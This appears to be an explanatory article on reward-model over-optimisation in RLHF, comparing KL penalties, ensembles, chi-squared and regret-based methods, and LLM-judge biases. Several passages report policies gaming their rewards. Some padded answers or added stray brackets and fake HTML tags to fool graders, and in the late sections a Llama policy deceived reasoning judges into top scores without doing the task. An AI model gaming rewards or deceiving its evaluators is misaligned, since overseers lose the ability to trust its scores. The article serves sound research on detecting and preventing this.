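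Much of that extra KL brings no extra reward. If true quality follows a bell curve, a gain of 2σ requires only 2 nats. Suppose a policy trained with reinforcement learning has gained 2σ but is 50 nats from the reference model. The other 48 nats are exactly the KL divergence between this policy and the lowest-KL policy with the same gain. They may reflect harmless habits, a loss of variety or something a judge would dislike, and we can't tell which from the KL divergence alone.

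At a KL divergence of 6 nats, best-of-n may already be past its peak while a policy trained with reinforcement learning has hardly improved. Gao and colleagues found that KL gave clean trends within each method, but they advise against using it to compare how much different methods have optimised.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* suggests the proxy score as an alternative scale to KL divergence. The curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when plotted against it. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy score at first to match best-of-n's gold score, but it then peaked at a higher gold score. If both methods had been stopped at their peaks, a developer who chose best-of-n for its lower KL would have ended up with worse responses.

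### Did accuracy fall 17 points at 0.007 nats?

In the legal-reasoning run in *Better Call Reward*, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% while the reported KL stayed below 0.01 nats. The policy appears to have become much worse while barely changing from the reference model.

The fall is not very surprising, given the reward. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a formula rather than a learned reward model to score responses. The formula counted the citations, legal terms and words in each response, compared each count with the untrained model's average, and added the results with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. Whether the answer was correct had no effect on the reward.

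The reported KL is harder to explain. If it were a figure per response, the inequality that Aminian and colleagues use would limit how far accuracy could have moved from the untrained model's:

| Training step | Reported KL (nats) | Correct answers out of 84 | Largest possible change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | 42 | 2.2 points |
| 30 | 0.00198 | 37 | 3.1 points |
| 45 | 0.00725 | 28 | 6.0 points |

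The measured drop in accuracy between steps 15 and 45 was 16.7 points. It would have been only 8.2 points even if accuracy had first risen by the full 2.2 points and then fallen to 6.0 points below its starting level.

The most likely explanation is that the KL is an average per token. The paper does not specify this, but Hugging Face's software for the same training algorithm estimates KL token by token. Responses averaged 136 tokens at step 5 and could not exceed 256. At those lengths, 0.00725 nats per token would be 1.0 to 1.9 nats per response, which is more than enough for a 17-point fall.

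The figures are also noisy. Each KL value comes from the training batch at that step, which contained only 32 responses, eight to each of four prompts. The accuracy figures come from 84 different questions. Treating the two accuracy tests as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 31 points for the fall. A true fall near 2 points would be consistent with even a per-response KL of 0.007. Chance also affected every score, because there was only one training run and the model sampled its answers at random instead of always giving the most probable one.

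In the later test on 320 questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because the model stopped giving answers in the required format. The prompt asked it to finish with the line "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of responses with such a line fell from 90% to 11%. The trained model got 66% of the roughly 35 questions it answered right, compared with 56% of those it answered before training. With so few answers, this is only weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability.

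The reward formula and the length limit together may explain the missing lines. The formula kept rewarding extra words up to about 308, but the software capped every response at 256 tokens. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many probably ended before the model reached its answer. The researchers could not rule out that the policy had also learned to avoid committing to an answer.

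Truncation would also explain how a slight drift per token could do so much damage. If a response grows long enough to lose its final answer line, an accuracy test marks the whole response wrong. The paper does not report how many answer lines were missing at step 45, so whether truncation had begun by then is unclear. Retesting the saved model with a higher length limit, as the researchers propose, would show how much of the final collapse was due to truncation.

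## Does a KL penalty prevent over-optimisation, and what else does?

A strong enough KL penalty will usually prevent over-optimisation, because a policy that stays very close to the reference model has little chance to exploit the reward model's errors. But such a policy also has little chance to improve, so the penalty is useful only if it produces a better policy than training without it and stopping early.

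### The case for the penalty

Reward models usually learn from responses that the reference model or a close relative wrote, so they are most reliable on responses of that kind. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state a formal version of this argument. Write e for the size of the reward model's error on a response. For any positive number s,

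average error under the policy ≤ (KL + log of the reference model's average of exp(s · e)) / s.

Only the KL term in the bound changes during training, so keeping it small limits how far the average error can grow. Suppose the reward model is right about every response except one in 10,000, which it misjudges by 10 points. With s chosen to make the bound as low as possible, the average error is at most 0.2 points at a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, 1.6 points at 1 nat and 6.2 points at 5 nats. The bound is low at 0.1 nats but too high to be much use at the divergences that many real runs reach.

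### Does it do more than early stopping?

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several penalty weights, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A heavier penalty made the gold score level off sooner. But when they plotted gold score against KL divergence, all the runs followed the same curve. At a given divergence, a penalised policy scored no better than an unpenalised one, so the penalty gave no benefit beyond that of stopping early.

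At the same KL divergence, a penalised policy scored higher with the proxy reward model than an unpenalised one, but no higher with the gold model. The penalty may have removed changes that added divergence without increasing the proxy reward, which left more room for changes that did increase it. The penalty therefore widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, and Gao and colleagues left it out of all their other experiments.

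Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their runs without a KL penalty were still somewhat restrained, because PPO discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy, which also slows drift from the reference model. They did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

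The KL penalty looked more useful in a newer experiment. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions, with and without a penalty, and used early stopping in every run. GPT-4.1 nano then compared the trained models' responses with a fixed set of answers.

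| Policy size | Win rate before reinforcement learning | Without a penalty | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

Early stopping alone did not match the penalty here. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, since the researchers tried several penalty weights for each model size and kept the best, while a run without a penalty has no weight to tune. GPT-4.1 nano had also supplied the preferences that trained the reward models. Still, a gain of 4 to 9 points at all three sizes is hard to reconcile with the idea that a penalty never does more than early stopping.

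### Errors too large for a penalty

The formal argument for the penalty does not cover heavy-tailed error distributions, in which the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The argument requires the reference model's average of exp(s · e) to be finite, and for these distributions it is infinite for every positive s.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy reward, modelled as true value plus an error, is heavy-tailed under the reference model. In that case, for any target reward and any KL divergence above zero, some policy exceeds the target on average while staying below that divergence. If true value is not heavy-tailed, the policy's average true value stays close to the reference model's.

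The construction makes extremely overrated responses slightly more likely. Suppose that, under the reference model, the probability of an error above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. The policy raises the combined probability of all responses with errors above some threshold t to 10/t and otherwise copies the reference model.

| Error threshold | Frequency under the reference model | Frequency under the policy | Rise in average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
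|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |

In the last row, 99,999 responses in 100,000 are no better or worse than before, but the average proxy reward has risen by 15. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same spread, that rise would take at least 150 nats of KL divergence. It takes less here because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity, while the errors grow much faster as responses become rarer.

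The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, the policy is more likely to drift a long way, perhaps improving as it does. They worry more about training that adjusts the penalty to hold KL divergence at a fixed target. The policy could then keep raising its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, sacrificing ordinary quality to stay at the target. Capping the reward rules this out but can create other errors. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a very large loss from growing.

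By contrast, if true value and error are independent and neither is heavy-tailed, the average true value of the best penalised policy grows without limit as the penalty weight approaches zero, provided that true value has no upper limit. This extends the earlier result for Gaussian errors, where optimisation is inefficient but never harmful. Kwa and colleagues also prove, under slightly stronger conditions, that heavy and light tails differ in the same way when one keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold, so the danger of heavy tails is not specific to KL divergence.

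#### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one with 1.4 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly like a bell curve, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, where the result was ambiguous.

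Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the experiments also included a search for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts. Its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that gave this response 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward for a KL divergence of 13 nats.

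These tests measured the reward model's scores, not its errors, although scores without heavy tails suggest that the errors lack them too. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. But if the finding is right, heavy tails do not explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on a response's true value. Whatever makes the reward model overrate a response may also make the response worse, as in the earlier three-response example, where the most overrated response was full of false claims.

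They give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The reward model scores responses outside the range −1 to 1 perfectly, but adds noise with standard deviation 2 to the scores of those inside it. Responses scoring above 1 then have an average quality of 0.74, but those scoring above 3 average only 0.34. An ordinary response with a lucky error is far more common at that level than an excellent one. (At extreme thresholds the average climbs back towards 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the noisy responses, those with quality near 1 need the least luck.)

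### When the reference model is the worse guide

A KL penalty favours whatever the reference model already does, including its mistakes. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured this drawback in a two-layer transformer small enough for them to compute every answer's exact probability. They trained it on 64 single-digit multiplications. A program rewarded the correct answer to each question and, by design, one wrong answer.

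At the start, about 13% of the answers that earned the reward were wrong. In one version, each wrong answer earned the reward on only one question. Training without a KL penalty reduced that share to 2.5% and raised accuracy to about 98%. With a penalty weight of 0.3, the share stayed at about 13%, and accuracy reached only 82%.

The exact solution for KL-penalised training accounts for the difference. It multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers to a question by the same factor, so if 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong before training, 13% are wrong afterwards. Accuracy then cannot exceed about 87% at any penalty weight. Ordinary training can do better because the model uses the same parameters for every question. If "43", which is never a correct answer, earns the reward on one question and fails on the other 63, the updates from those 63 make it less likely on every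 question, including the one where it is rewarded.

The same mechanism can also make things worse. When the same wrong answer earned the reward on every question, training never discouraged it. At a moderately high learning rate, training without a penalty raised the share of wrong answers by 60 percentage points. A penalty that preserved the reference model's mix of answers would have helped there. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference model's mix of rewarded answers is better than the mix training would produce. They planted the errors themselves in a model with about 100,000 parameters, so the size of the effect in a real language model is unknown.

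Wang and colleagues object more broadly that training with a penalty still maximises the same faulty reward, only within a smaller region around the reference model. The penalty limits the damage but doesn't fix the reward, and it can exclude good policies that are far from that model.

### Why many training runs drop it

Developers have most often abandoned the KL penalty when training reasoning models. The GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams left it out when training on tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. DAPO, which describes an open training system, argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, and that there is no need to prevent this.

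Ackermann and colleagues found results that fit this pattern on school mathematics problems. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models with a program that checked the answer and its format, and then again with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the grader. The grader could see the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5.

| Source of reward | Policy size | Accuracy before training | Without a penalty | With a KL penalty |
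|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the program as grader, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points and barely changed the larger one's. With the language model as grader, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability without a penalty. Unpenalised policies learned to fool the grader by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger policy's results come from single runs, but a fall from 37.5% to 1.9% is too large to be ordinary variation.

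Developers therefore have good reason to drop the KL penalty when training on mathematics, but their success without it is weak evidence about training against a learned reward model. Supporters of the penalty can fairly reply that it was meant for cases where the reward is easy to fool.

### Several reward models instead of one

Other methods try to make the reward harder to exploit. A stronger verifier did this in the medical experiments at Scale AI, but a larger model costs more to train and run. In 2023, a cheaper option was to train several copies of a small one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting values and a different order of examples. They combined the five scores in three ways:

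- The mean of the scores.
- The lowest score.
- The mean minus a multiple of the variance, so that disagreement lowers the reward.

Suppose four of five reward models score a response at 2 and the fifth scores it at 7, while all five score another response at 2.5. Using the mean favours the first response, 3 to 2.5. Using the lowest score favours the second, 2.5 to 2. The third method also favours the second, because subtracting 0.5 times the variance from the mean leaves the first response with a score of 1 and the second with 2.5. A policy can exploit one faulty model if the developer uses the mean, but under the other two methods it must exploit most or all of them.

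Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and, in some runs, reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n with n up to 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious methods of combining the ensemble's scores showed no over-optimisation, but taking the mean still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

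Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious methods reduced the decline in gold score but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01, which barely lowered the score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and this made the final policy significantly worse. The best argument for a KL penalty may be that a light one can eliminate the decline that remains when another method has already prevented most of it.

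In a later, less encouraging result, Wang and colleagues found that policies trained with ensembles peaked at gold gains of 0.94 and 1.00, below the 1.20 of plain PPO with a single reward model. Coste and colleagues had mostly compared policies at the end of training, when over-optimisation against a single reward model had already lowered the gold score, while Wang and colleagues compared each method's best checkpoint. An ensemble could easily do better in the first comparison and worse in the second. Its members also share their training data and a pretrained starting point, so they can all overrate the same response, and no way of combining their scores will reveal the error.

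### Fresh comparisons

Retraining the reward model addresses the drift more directly. The developer collects comparisons of the current policy's responses and updates the reward model on them, so that it learns from the kind of responses it now has to score. The developer then resumes training the policy.

Bai and colleagues tested this at Anthropic. They trained one reward model on comparisons of early models' responses, and another on a dataset of the same size that also included responses from later, more optimised models. They then trained a policy for helpfulness against each reward model. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the newer responses. The advantage therefore came from which responses people had compared, not from the amount of data.

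Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict the benefit. A policy that travels a distance d (the square root of its KL divergence) gains d(α − β log d). If the developer splits the journey into k equal stages and retrains the reward model before each, every stage gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The k stages together gain

d(α − β log d) + βd log k,

so retraining adds βd log k. With the earlier illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a single stage peaks at a gain of 0.90 at 20 nats. Over the same distance, two stages would gain 1.52 and four would gain 2.14.

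The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same after every retraining and that the distances add up. It can't hold for large k, because the predicted gain grows without limit and reaches 7.1 standard deviations at a thousand stages. This is because the fitted curve is infinitely steep at the start, and each retraining returns the policy to that part of the curve. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail below some minimum distance per stage but did not know what that minimum was. The formula also predicts that retraining will not recover anything lost to ordinary random error, which affects α.

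### Charging more for rare responses

A different penalty can close the loophole that heavy-tailed errors open. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = the sum, over all responses y, of (π(y | x) − π₀(y | x))² / π₀(y | x).

Dividing by the reference probability makes rare responses very expensive. The penalty uses the square root, which behaves quite differently from KL divergence when a rare behaviour rises to 10% of responses:

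| Frequency under the reference model | KL (nats) | Square root of χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.60 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 | 100 |

The square root matters because no policy can change the reward model's average error by more than σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of that error among the reference model's responses. This holds even for heavy-tailed errors, as long as σ is finite. In the earlier example with errors above a million, the policy's KL divergence was only 0.0003 nats, but its √χ² would be about 10,000.

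Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on a chi-squared penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. They assume only that proxy and true reward have a correlation of r among the reference model's responses, and train the policy for the worst true reward that fits this assumption. If g is the policy's gain in proxy reward, the guaranteed gain in true reward is

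r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²),

with both rewards measured in their own standard deviations. The difference χ² − g² is the part of the drift that did nothing for the proxy. A policy pays for this part because the worst true reward might be hiding there.

The guarantee of a true gain disappears after a small amount of optimisation. For best-of-n, χ² equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If proxy scores follow a bell curve and r is 0.6, best-of-4 guarantees a true gain of 0.24 standard deviations, while best-of-10 could cause a loss of 0.18. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further. Since χ² is always at least exp(KL) − 1, a policy at 10 nats has a √χ² of at least 148, and the formula allows a very large loss. The penalty may still steer training well at such distances, but it no longer guarantees a true gain.

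Liu and colleagues compared their method with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty on tasks that included traffic control, pandemic policy and a language-model task with a 70-million-parameter proxy. Liu's method did better under the worst plausible reward, the case it trains for, but was only competitive on the true reward. Developers also have to choose r without knowing the true reward, and Liu and colleagues found no principled way to do this.

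### Hedging between plausible rewards

Optimising for the worst case can make a policy too conservative. Wang and colleagues therefore minimise regret, the difference between the policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same reward function.

Suppose three responses score 2, 1 and 0, and the reward model's errors might total as much as 2 points across them. A policy that always gives the first response risks a regret of 1, because the second might really be worth 3 and the first only 2. Giving the first response 75% of the time and the second 25% reduces the largest possible regret to 0.75, the minimum for any policy. A policy that maximises its worst-case reward would split its responses evenly between the first two, following the reward model's ranking less closely to protect against the worst case.

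There are too many real responses to list, so the practical version adds a bonus to sampled responses that might be better than their scores indicate. It also assumes that the reward model's errors grow with KL divergence. The method therefore uses KL divergence to estimate how far to trust the reward model, without penalising the policy for it.

They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model five times with each method, without a KL penalty, and used a larger reward model as the gold standard.

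| Method | Highest gold gain | KL at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising regret | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Ensemble, penalised for disagreement | 1.00 | 36 |
| Ensemble, mean score | 0.94 | 33 |
| Maximising worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 |

The method improves on GRPO, the standard algorithm it modifies, by about 13%. The researchers used a stronger reward model to set the size of the assumed errors and tune the other settings, so a developer would need some access to a trustworthy judge to reproduce this improvement. Like every other method in the comparison, it could still over-optimise, getting worse after drifting too far.

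### Avoiding sharp peaks

If a few stray brackets can turn a low score into a high one, the reward has a sharp peak. True quality should not change so abruptly between similar responses, so Ackermann and colleagues steer training towards regions where the reward changes gradually. They do this without penalising distance from the reference model.

Their method, gradient regularisation, subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the training gradient from the objective. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights raises the reward fastest, and its length is how steeply the reward rises. To estimate this term, the researchers shift the weights slightly along the gradient, compute the gradient again and compare the two. In one set of mathematics runs, this lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds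 spent generating the responses.

In the instruction-following experiment, policies trained this way won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of comparisons at the three sizes, 1.6 to 6.4 points more than with a KL penalty. On mathematics, with the language model as grader, accuracy reached 41.0% for the smaller policy and 67.8% for the larger one, compared with 24.2% and 55.5% for the KL penalty. With the program as grader, it reached 56.2% and 75.7%, so, unlike the KL penalty, this method did not limit accuracy there.

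Periodically replacing the reference model with a copy of the current policy may work for a similar reason. On the Reddit summarisation task, these resets raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a gold reward model. In theory, a series of resets has the same best policy as a single, weaker KL penalty, but no fixed penalty weight the researchers tried did as well, so the path training takes seems to affect the result. After each reset, the gradient grew, then shrank as the reward levelled off, and the reward model's errors on the policy's responses shrank with it. However, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy that already won 82.5% of the time gained nothing from resets.

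The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes that responses vary continuously, which text does not, and that similar responses have similar true quality, although one wrong digit can ruin a proof. The method also does not protect against small but steady increases in reward for the wrong behaviour. If a reward model gives slightly more credit for every extra sentence, a policy could learn to write very long answers while the gradient stayed small.

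## Can the judge be the one that is wrong?

A disagreement between a reward model and a judge does not show which is wrong. The reward model may have overrated the policy, or the judge may have underrated it. Both may also be correct by different standards.

Suppose a later checkpoint scores higher with the reward model but loses to an earlier one under the judge. Each explanation predicts something different:

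| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The reward model is wrong | Experts with enough time, or an answer key, side with the judge on the disputed responses |
| The judge is wrong | Experts side with the reward model, or the verdict flips after a change that leaves quality alone, such as swapping the order of the responses |
| The standards differ | The disagreement shrinks once both evaluators follow the same instructions |

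A panel at Scale AI preferred a trained medical policy when it used a rubric, and the untrained model when it did not. The panel's members were the same both times, so the two results clearly reflect different standards. A more accurate judge would not resolve such a case, and the developer has to decide which standard matters.

These checks start from a disagreement, so they can't catch an error that the reward model and the judge share.

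### What model judges favour

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of responses that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In some pairs, one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In others, the content was identical but one version used Markdown, which produces headings, bullet points and bold type. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the longer or Markdown version, minus the share on which it prefers the other one.

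| Judge | Bias towards Markdown | Bias towards the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

If ties count as half a win, a bias score of b turns an even contest into a win rate of (1 + b)/2. If two checkpoints are equally good but only one has learned to use Markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give that one a win rate of 88%. A developer could easily mistake this for a large improvement.

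Markdown can make a response easier to read, so a preference for it may be justified. Soumik therefore asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. With only 30 pairs, people's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, so it is uncertain how much more these judges favor Markdown than people do.

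The results for length differ between judges, so switching judges could change which checkpoint wins. With only 50 pairs of this kind, each score has a standard error of up to 0.14. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored longer responses, but Claude's apparent preference for shorter ones could be chance. When the longer response was more complete, all five judges chose it at least 88% of the time.

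Position bias, a preference for whichever response comes first, was at most 0.04. But Soumik measured it with two identical responses, and a judge that notices this can declare a tie. Order may matter more when two responses differ but are about equally good. Soumik cites another benchmark on which eight of nine judges always chose the first response. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that can also read images, found that many changed their verdicts when the order changed, and that they were even more vulnerable to length.

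The evidence on whether judges favour their own family of models is mixed. In Soumik's original comparisons of Gemini and Claude answers, judges did not consistently prefer answers from their own family. However, the judges in *MM-JudgeBias* tended to score their own responses higher than those of other models.

Even Soumik's best set-up, which asked the judge to reason step by step and repeated each comparison with the order reversed, matched human verdicts on only 71% of 400 comparisons. Some of the mismatch must come from the human raters, who also disagree with one another.

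#### Preferences that run in a circle

In an older example, *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare eight models built on LLaMA-7B. GPT-4 preferred Alpaca to a model called FeedME, and the best SuperHF model to Alpaca. But it preferred FeedME to that SuperHF model, even though the SuperHF model had the highest Elo rating of the eight.

Mukobi and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 has some of the same irrational preferences as people. But a judge that ranks responses consistently on every prompt can also produce a circle. Suppose it ranks three models, from best to worst, A, B, C on one prompt, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The circle comes from adding up results across prompts on which the models have different strengths. Showing that the judge itself is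 inconsistent would require a circle among three responses to the same prompt.

### Can a fixed bias make a curve turn?

Yang and colleagues argued that a fixed bias cannot make a judge's curve change direction. This is correct if the bias is a constant offset, because it cancels out of any comparison between checkpoints.

Most of the biases that Soumik measured are of a different kind. They attach to a feature of the response, such as its length, and training can change that feature. Write Q for true quality, f for the amount of the feature, and w for the number of points that the judge adds for each unit of it. The judge's score is then Q + w · f, and between two checkpoints

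change in the judge's score = change in Q + w × change in f.

The weight w can stay the same throughout training, so the judge's bias is fixed in the ordinary sense of the word, but the judge's curve can still turn because the responses change. In this invented example, the proxy adds 2 points for every 100 words and the judge deducts 2:

| Training step | Average words | True quality | Proxy reward | Judge's score |
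|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 50 | 54 | 46 |
| 200 | 300 | 56 | 62 | 50 |
| 400 | 600 | 58 | 70 | 46 |

In this case, quality improves throughout training, but the judge's score rises and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. The two scores show the usual pattern of over-optimisation, so a developer who trusted the judge would go back to a worse checkpoint.

A judge that favors longer responses can hide a real decline in quality. If quality had fallen from 56 to 52 between steps 200 and 400 while responses grew from 300 to 600 words, a judge that added 2 points for every 100 words would have given scores of 62 and then 64.

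Wang and colleagues added a bonus to a rubric reward, and it had the same effect in real training. The rule for earning the bonus never changed, but the bonus distorted the reward once a policy began to use the rewarded feature.

Exploitation tended to begin earlier when the feature was more strongly associated with good responses. Wang and colleagues measured this association with an odds ratio, calculated for each run from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. In the two runs with the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, exploitation began at steps 478 and 460. In the two with the highest, 1.02 and 1.09, it began at steps 68 and 116. This is possibly because ordinary training already reinforces a feature that tends to accompany good responses, which gives the policy more chances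 to receive the bonus. With only six runs, the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds more widely, biases about length and formatting could distort a curve early, because longer and better-organised answers often are better.

Such a bias would have to be very strong to explain the 21.5-point fall in Yang and colleagues' science run. Their judge also answered a yes-or-no question about each criterion, which leaves less room for a general dislike of long answers than an overall rating would. This and the template-like responses they found make a real decline the more likely explanation.

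A more direct test would compare responses of equal length from the two checkpoints, or rewrite both sets in the same style and rerun the judge. If the earlier checkpoint still wins, length or style cannot be the whole explanation.

### When the reward model and the judge share an error

A second evaluator is a useful check only to the extent that it doesn't share the first one's errors. Suppose the reward model's score is the sum of true quality, an error it shares with the judge, and a separate error of its own. Suppose the judge's score is the sum of true quality, the same shared error, and its own separate error. These four quantities are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

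Responses that the reward model scores at 3 then have an average quality of 1, but the judge gives them an average score of 2. The judge's lower score correctly indicates that the reward model's score is too high, but half of the judge's average score comes from the error it shares with the reward model. Averaging the scores of many judges with this error would still give 2.

For example, in the SuperHF project, Mukobi and colleagues, like Anthropic's researchers, trained two reward models on different halves of their preference data, one for training policies and the other for testing them. The two models tended to score any given response similarly. According to the test model, reinforcement learning greatly improved a policy that started from an instruction-tuned model. But GPT-4's comparisons gave that policy a much lower Elo rating, and the researchers suspected over-optimisation.

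#### An 8-billion-parameter model near the top of the leaderboard

In these examples, at least one evaluator exposed the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the evaluator meant to serve as ground truth also failed.

Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored responses on a scale from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 labelled examples. The researchers used these to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

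The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold judge's, although it mainly helped by stopping them from producing badly formatted output.

The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. Throughout training, the gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

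The non-reasoning judges produced the familiar pattern of over-optimisation. Most policies eventually received the top training score of 9, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges generally raised the peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge, at four weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and saw similar over-optimisation at every weight.

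With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the training scores again came close to the maximum, but this time the gold scores rose too, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. A developer who looked only at the two curves would have concluded that the training had worked.

The researchers also read the responses. A Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to deceive the judges into giving high scores to responses that did not do the task. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy did not write the essay, but the gold judge gave its response 9 out of 9. All 100 responses the researchers inspected followed the same strategy. The gold judge's instructions already included a warning about responses designed to win a high score, and more specific warnings did not help.

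The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared its responses with those of a fixed opponent. The second Llama policy below came from a smaller experiment, in which the training judge compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
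| Llama policy, trained with a judge that scores single responses | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

In creative writing, GPT-4.1 rated both policies above its own responses. These scores include the benchmark's statistical correction for style. Without it, the policy trained on pairs scored 99.2% in creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts, so the correction removed only a small part of the undeserved advantage. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark, so training against a reasoning judge does not always produce a policy that deceives other judges this well.

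#### Copying a judge can copy its mistakes

The usual test of a training judge is its agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses, but this agreement did not predict which runs would raise the gold score. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score by the end of training |
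|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | High |

Two of the judges had almost identical agreement, 86.0 and 85.9, but only the one that had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning led to high gold scores. Judges that had learned from shorter versions of that reasoning, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, generally produced policies with lower gold scores.

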